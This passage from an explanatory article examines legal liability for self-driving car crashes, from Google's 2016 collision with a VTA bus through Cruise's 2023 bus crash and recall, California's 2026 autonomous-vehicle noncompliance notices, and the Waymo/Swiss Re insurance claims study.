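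Urmson told the senators in writing that in seven years Google's cars had been in 17 minor crashes "while driving autonomously", and that the vast majority resulted from distracted or inattentive driving by other people. That number is hard to reconcile with Google's own list. Seventeen was the total usually given in January, before the bus crash, and it included at least five crashes in manual mode. Urmson seems to have used the old total, in which case he left out the bus crash, the only one for which Google had accepted responsibility. He did tell the committee that Google published the details of every crash on its website.

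Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeatedly asked whether there should be minimum standards for privacy and protection against hacking, and only Cummings said yes. Urmson complained that 23 states had introduced 53 bills on self-driving cars in two years, with no common approach. He asked Congress to let the Secretary of Transportation approve new designs that were at least as safe as the existing federal standards required.

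### The rules of 2016 and 2018

A document from the U.S. House of Representatives (2016) indicates that NHTSA released its guidelines in September 2016. The agency had intended to release them about two months earlier. In June, Joseph had described NHTSA's plan to advise manufacturers on deploying the cars safely and offer the states model policies, without writing formal regulations. Claybrook objected that anything short of mandatory standards could endanger the public. Rosekind's remarks in March suggest that the agency had the bus crash in mind while writing the guidelines, but officials had announced plans for them in January, before the crash, and there is no good evidence that the crash changed their content.

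The case that the collision influenced California's rules is weaker still. By January 2016, the DMV had been working on its regulations for nearly three years and was already a year late with those for public use, according to Pritchard. In its December 2015 draft, the department excluded cars without a driver but promised to address them in later rules, LexisNexis reported. When it moved towards allowing them in autumn 2016, it was following a plan it had announced before the collision.

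In October 2016 Google, still dissatisfied, joined carmakers in objecting to the state's new proposals, according to Fortune's *Why Google Is So Unhappy With California's Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Roughly 50 companies had permission to test in California by the time the DMV submitted new rules for driverless cars, ClimateWire reported. From April 2018 the department could issue permits for cars with nobody in the driver's seat, which Consumer Watchdog had opposed before and after the crash.

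## Who pays: the liability debate from 2016 to 2026

The outcome of VTA's damage claim does not appear to be public. VTA estimated the damage to the bus at $2,000 to $3,000, and on 9 March 2016 an outside claims adjuster had not yet decided who was liable. Press reports mention neither a police investigation nor a lawsuit. When the crash became public, Pritchard wrote that there might never be a legal decision on fault if the damage was negligible and neither side pushed the case. Neither side had much reason to push it, since lawyers and expert witnesses would soon have cost more than repairing the bus.

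### Why the bus crash was an easy case

Google had built the self-driving system, operated the car and employed the test driver. An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work. Google would therefore have been liable whether a court blamed the test driver for failing to brake or the software for pulling out. The only open question was how to divide the cost between Google and VTA.

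California's traffic rules favoured VTA. Section 22107 of the state's Vehicle Code forbids drivers from moving left or right on a roadway until they can do so with reasonable safety, and section 22106 applies the same test to starting a stopped vehicle. Neither rule depends on lane lines, so the Lexus had to wait for a safe gap even though it shared a lane with the bus. Templeton was right that the bus driver had no duty to let the car in.

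Google's best argument would probably have rested on section 21750, which requires a driver overtaking on the left to pass at a safe distance. By Google's measurement, the bus had less than a foot to spare even if the Lexus stayed still, and a court might have thought that too close. VTA could have replied that the rule applies to overtaking a vehicle travelling in the same direction, whereas the Lexus had stopped at the curb.

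If both sides were partly to blame, California's comparative fault rule would have divided the cost according to their shares of the blame. The state's Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab* in 1975. In an invented example where the bus had $2,500 of damage and Google was 80% to blame, Google would owe VTA $2,000 and VTA would bear the other $500.

The rule also applies to the damage to the Lexus. Suppose the repairs cost $10,000. VTA, with 20% of the blame, would owe Google $2,000, the same amount Google owed VTA. If the bus driver bore no blame, VTA would collect the full $2,500 and owe nothing. VTA therefore had a financial reason to say its driver was not responsible, while Google's phrase "some responsibility" was consistent with almost any split.

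### When a customer sits behind the wheel

The case would have been harder if Google had sold the Lexus to a customer. The customer would then have been behind the wheel instead of a Google employee, and VTA would have had to decide whether to pursue the customer, the manufacturer or both.

A claim against the customer would rest on negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. Savirimuthu (2016), in *Google car crash*, discussed the collision mainly under UK law, which requires the same care of drivers however advanced the car is. He thought it made sense to keep drivers responsible because software was still worse than people at handling the unexpected. In his view, the Google car had acted on the assumption that the bus driver was rational and would give way, and a human would know, or should know, that this does not always happen.

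But Google's trained test driver had made the same assumption, so a court might well find that a customer in the same seat had taken reasonable care. It might also find that both the driver and the customer were careless. A claim against the customer is least likely to succeed when the software makes a mistake that most people would make, and the injured party would then need a claim against the manufacturer.

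Some carmakers tried to settle the question of liability in advance. Scientific American's *Who's Responsible When a Self-Driving Car Crashes?* (2016), which opens with the bus crash, reported that Volvo had promised in October 2015 to pay for any injury or property damage caused by IntelliSafe Autopilot, a fully autonomous system it planned to introduce by 2020. Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer at Volvo, said the system would have duplicate cameras, radars, brakes, computers and steering motors, so a person would never need to intervene and could not be at fault.

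The promise would have spared Volvo's customers a good deal of worry, but Coelingh's reason for it does not cover a crash like Google's. Nothing on the Lexus broke, and backup brakes do not help if the software doesn't apply the brakes. Under the promise, Volvo could also have accepted liability for everything its own car caused and still argued that a bus driver had caused part of the damage. Volvo had no such car on sale by 2020, so the promise was never tested in a dispute of this kind.

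Volvo made no such offer for Pilot Assist, which could steer, brake and accelerate on highways but required the driver to pay attention. Touch sensors on the steering wheel checked that the driver was engaged. General Motors also told drivers to stay alert when using Super Cruise. Bryant Walker Smith called such systems the "mushy middle of automation" because it is not always clear where the driver's part ends and the machine's begins. Scientific American reported that companies were widely expected to have to take the blame eventually, but the drivers of these cars could still end up paying.

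### Was the software defective?

A claim against the manufacturer would normally rest on product liability law, under which the injured party must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In *Products Liability and Autonomous Vehicles*, Webb (2016) began with the bus crash and argued that courts' existing tests for a defect are poorly suited to self-driving cars.

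A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as a badly made tyre does. Webb argued that software errors do not fit this category because nobody manufactures software in the ordinary sense. In the bus crash, the software apparently did what its designers had built it to do, so VTA would have had to argue that the design itself was unreasonably dangerous.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. Webb objected that ordinary consumers have no settled expectations of something as complicated as a self-driving car, and that manufacturers would have to warn them about the cars' limits while advertising their safety. Under the second, courts weigh the design's danger against its usefulness, and usually require the injured party to show that a safer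 alternative was available. For driving software, this could mean hiring scarce and expensive experts to compare algorithms.

Google supplied evidence of a safer alternative when it changed its software after the bus crash. Webb noted that some courts would not admit such a change as evidence, because doing so could discourage companies from fixing their products. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of later fixes in strict product liability cases.

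Webb was less convincing in writing that no legal framework existed for assigning liability when a car like Google's "crashes itself". Ordinary negligence law and comparative fault could have dealt with VTA's claim. Webb also wrote that NHTSA had placed responsibility for accidents on the self-driving vehicle, whether or not a person was inside. This seems to refer to the letter of 4 February 2016, in which NHTSA interpreted the word "driver" in federal safety standards and did not address liability.

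Webb's solution was a "reasonable car standard", which would hold a manufacturer liable only if its car behaved differently from how another reasonable self-driving car would have in the same situation. Courts would compare the car's recorded data with data from similar cars, which Webb expected to be cheaper and less confusing than comparing lines of code.

Other reasonable cars are hard to find for the comparison, and Webb conceded that the sample would be small at first. In February 2016 it would have consisted largely of Google's own fleet, and comparing cars that run the same software cannot reveal a mistake they all make. The standard could also excuse a failing shared by the whole industry. If every company's cars pulled out in front of buses, doing so would be normal for a self-driving car, even though it damaged VTA's bus.

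It may be simpler to treat the company as the driver. VTA would then need to show only that the Lexus drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, and Google would pay much as an employer pays for a careless chauffeur. Showing that the car moved left before it was safe would be enough, and nobody would have to examine the algorithm. Courts would still have to decide whether a careful human is the right standard for a machine that has sensors facing in all directions and doesn't tire. For a low-speed merge, that standard seems demanding enough to be useful and is at least familiar.

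### What recorded data can settle

Each of these claims depends on knowing what happened. Robert Peterson, the insurance law expert, expected recorded data to end disputes over the facts. Webb thought recorders would mostly help manufacturers, because most collisions result from human error and the data would prove it.

Even with data showing how fast the bus was going and when the Lexus began to move, people still have to judge whether it was reasonable to expect the bus to yield and how much of the blame belongs to a driver who leaves less than a foot of clearance.

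Smith was also more cautious than Peterson, saying there "might be data that might tend to show fault or no fault". In Stanford CIS's *Blame game*, he predicted that companies would settle quickly when their technology appeared to be at fault and fight hard when they blamed the other driver. Quick settlements would get many injured people their money sooner, but the crashes most likely to produce useful rulings about defective software would rarely reach a judge.

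### Smith's case for existing law

Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, concluded that existing product liability law, though imperfect, was "probably compatible" with self-driving cars. Most claims after a crash are against drivers, but when software does the driving, more will be against the companies that made it. The industry would therefore pay a larger share of crash costs, but Smith expected the total to shrink because the software would be much safer and there would be fewer crashes.

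Suppose, for illustration, that crashes now cost $100 million a year and manufacturers pay $5 million of it. If self-driving cars cut the total to $30 million and manufacturers pay $20 million, their bill quadruples even though the public is much better off. Smith thought the real costs would be large but not extraordinary. He called his figures order-of-magnitude estimates, and for simplicity he often assumed, in what he called "pure fantasy", that every vehicle drove itself on every trip.

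He also distinguished the amount a company will have to pay from its uncertainty about that amount. A company can include predictable costs in the price of the car, but if it cannot predict them, it may delay the car or charge too much for it, and people may then die in crashes that the car would have prevented. Even predictable costs can distort the choice between cars. A self-driving car may look more expensive than a less safe ordinary car because its purchase price includes the cost of future crashes, whereas the buyer of an ordinary car pays for crashes through insurance premiums and leaves some of the cost to victims.

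Smith suggested that companies could reduce this problem by selling rides instead of cars. A taxi company can spread the cost of crashes over many fares and adjust its prices as it learns more. Waymo later chose to sell rides, which also made liability simpler for the people its cars hit. One company is responsible for both the software and the operation of the car, as Google was for the Lexus in the 2016 collision.

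Webb and Smith disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Webb mainly asked how one injured person proves a defect, and Smith asked whether the industry can afford the total cost. Product liability could be affordable for manufacturers partly because small claims are too expensive to bring. Smith recognised this danger, writing that the shift from negligence to product liability would improve compensation only if victims could recover more of their costs. A rule that requires a software expert is almost useless for a $2,500 scrape, which is a good reason to let the injured party prove a defect from how the car drove.

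### Cruise's bus crash and recall

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The car was travelling at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal (2023) reported that nobody was hurt and the car was moderately damaged.

The bus was articulated, like the one in Mountain View, and again the software predicted its movement wrongly. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software still based its prediction on the expected movement of the hidden front section and treated the rear as following it, so the car braked too late.

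Cruise's software could no longer detect half the bus, and it relied on an old prediction instead of responding to the slowing section in front of the car. Google's 2016 fix would not have helped, because it addressed errors in predicting whether a bus would yield.

Cruise updated all its cars on 25 March and submitted a recall report on 3 April covering 300 units of its driving system. No car had to go back to a dealer, and there were no customers to notify because Cruise and General Motors owned all the cars. The recall mainly put the error and the correction on the public record, in much more detail than Google had given in 2016.

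The record would also have helped anyone bringing a product liability claim. Cruise traced the error to a software release of 12 January 2023. If the previous release would have handled the bus correctly, a safer alternative had been running on Cruise's own cars ten weeks before the crash, and the injured party would have had little need for an expert to devise one. But a recall corrects a product and does not compensate anyone. The city still had to seek payment separately for any damage to its bus, and Cruise was the obvious company to ask because it both made and operated the car.

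### Police notices for driverless cars

Traffic tickets posed a more basic problem. San Bruno police stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. "Our citation books don't have a box for robot," the department wrote, according to Land Line.

California had already passed AB 1777 to deal with this in 2024. Under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, an officer who sees a self-driving car apparently breaking a traffic law may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The provision could not take effect until the DMV had written regulations, which the state approved on 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

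The notices began on 1 July 2026. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) instructs the officer to leave the notice with the car's registration papers, hand it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as potentially dangerous to others. A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

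According to Land Line, critics complained that AB 1777 specified no consequence for receiving a notice or for failing to report one. The DMV has addressed the second gap, but a notice still carries no automatic fine. A notice mainly serves to inform the department, which has considerable power over the company's permit. In November 2026, for example, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

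A notice has only a modest effect on who pays after a crash. It records an alleged violation and its date, time and place, which could help an injured person. But the company may contest the notice, and the statute creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. An officer must also observe the violation, so a collision like the one in 2016 would probably have produced no notice unless an officer happened to be watching El Camino Real.

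### Insurance claims against Waymo

Insurance claims give some idea of how often other people have asked Waymo to pay. In December 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, published *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles*. It compares liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with claims against human drivers. The human figures came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving, according to Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*.

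| Comparison group | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of 2018–2021 models | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The second group matters because newer cars often have automatic emergency braking and other aids, and Waymo's advantage over them was almost as large.

Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 over the same distance. Two is a small number, but even with seven injury claims, Waymo would have had 72% fewer than the human drivers.

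Crash counts don't measure liability. Waymo (2024) noted that its crash data covered collisions "independent of who was at fault", whereas a liability claim seeks payment from the party that allegedly caused the harm. In most of the collisions on Google's early list, somebody had run into the back of its car. All of these count as crashes, but few would have given the other driver a good claim against Google. The bus crash would both count as a crash and support a good claim against the company.

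This may partly explain why Waymo's advantage looks larger in claims than in crashes. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found that Waymo had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The two studies cover different periods and distances, so the gap between 55% and 88% is only suggestive.

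The claims study was still the largest of its kind cited in the 2026 paper, but it was rather old by then. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, about eight times the distance in the study. Waymo helped produce the results, though Swiss Re had some reason to want them right because its business is pricing such risks.

Claims also reflect factors other than bad driving. Peterson's point about recorded data applies here, because a driver who knows that a Waymo filmed the collision may not file a weak claim that he would have tried against another motorist. On the other hand, a wealthy company may attract claims that an ordinary motorist would not. Insurance records can also miss small losses that a company pays for directly, as Google could have done with the bus.
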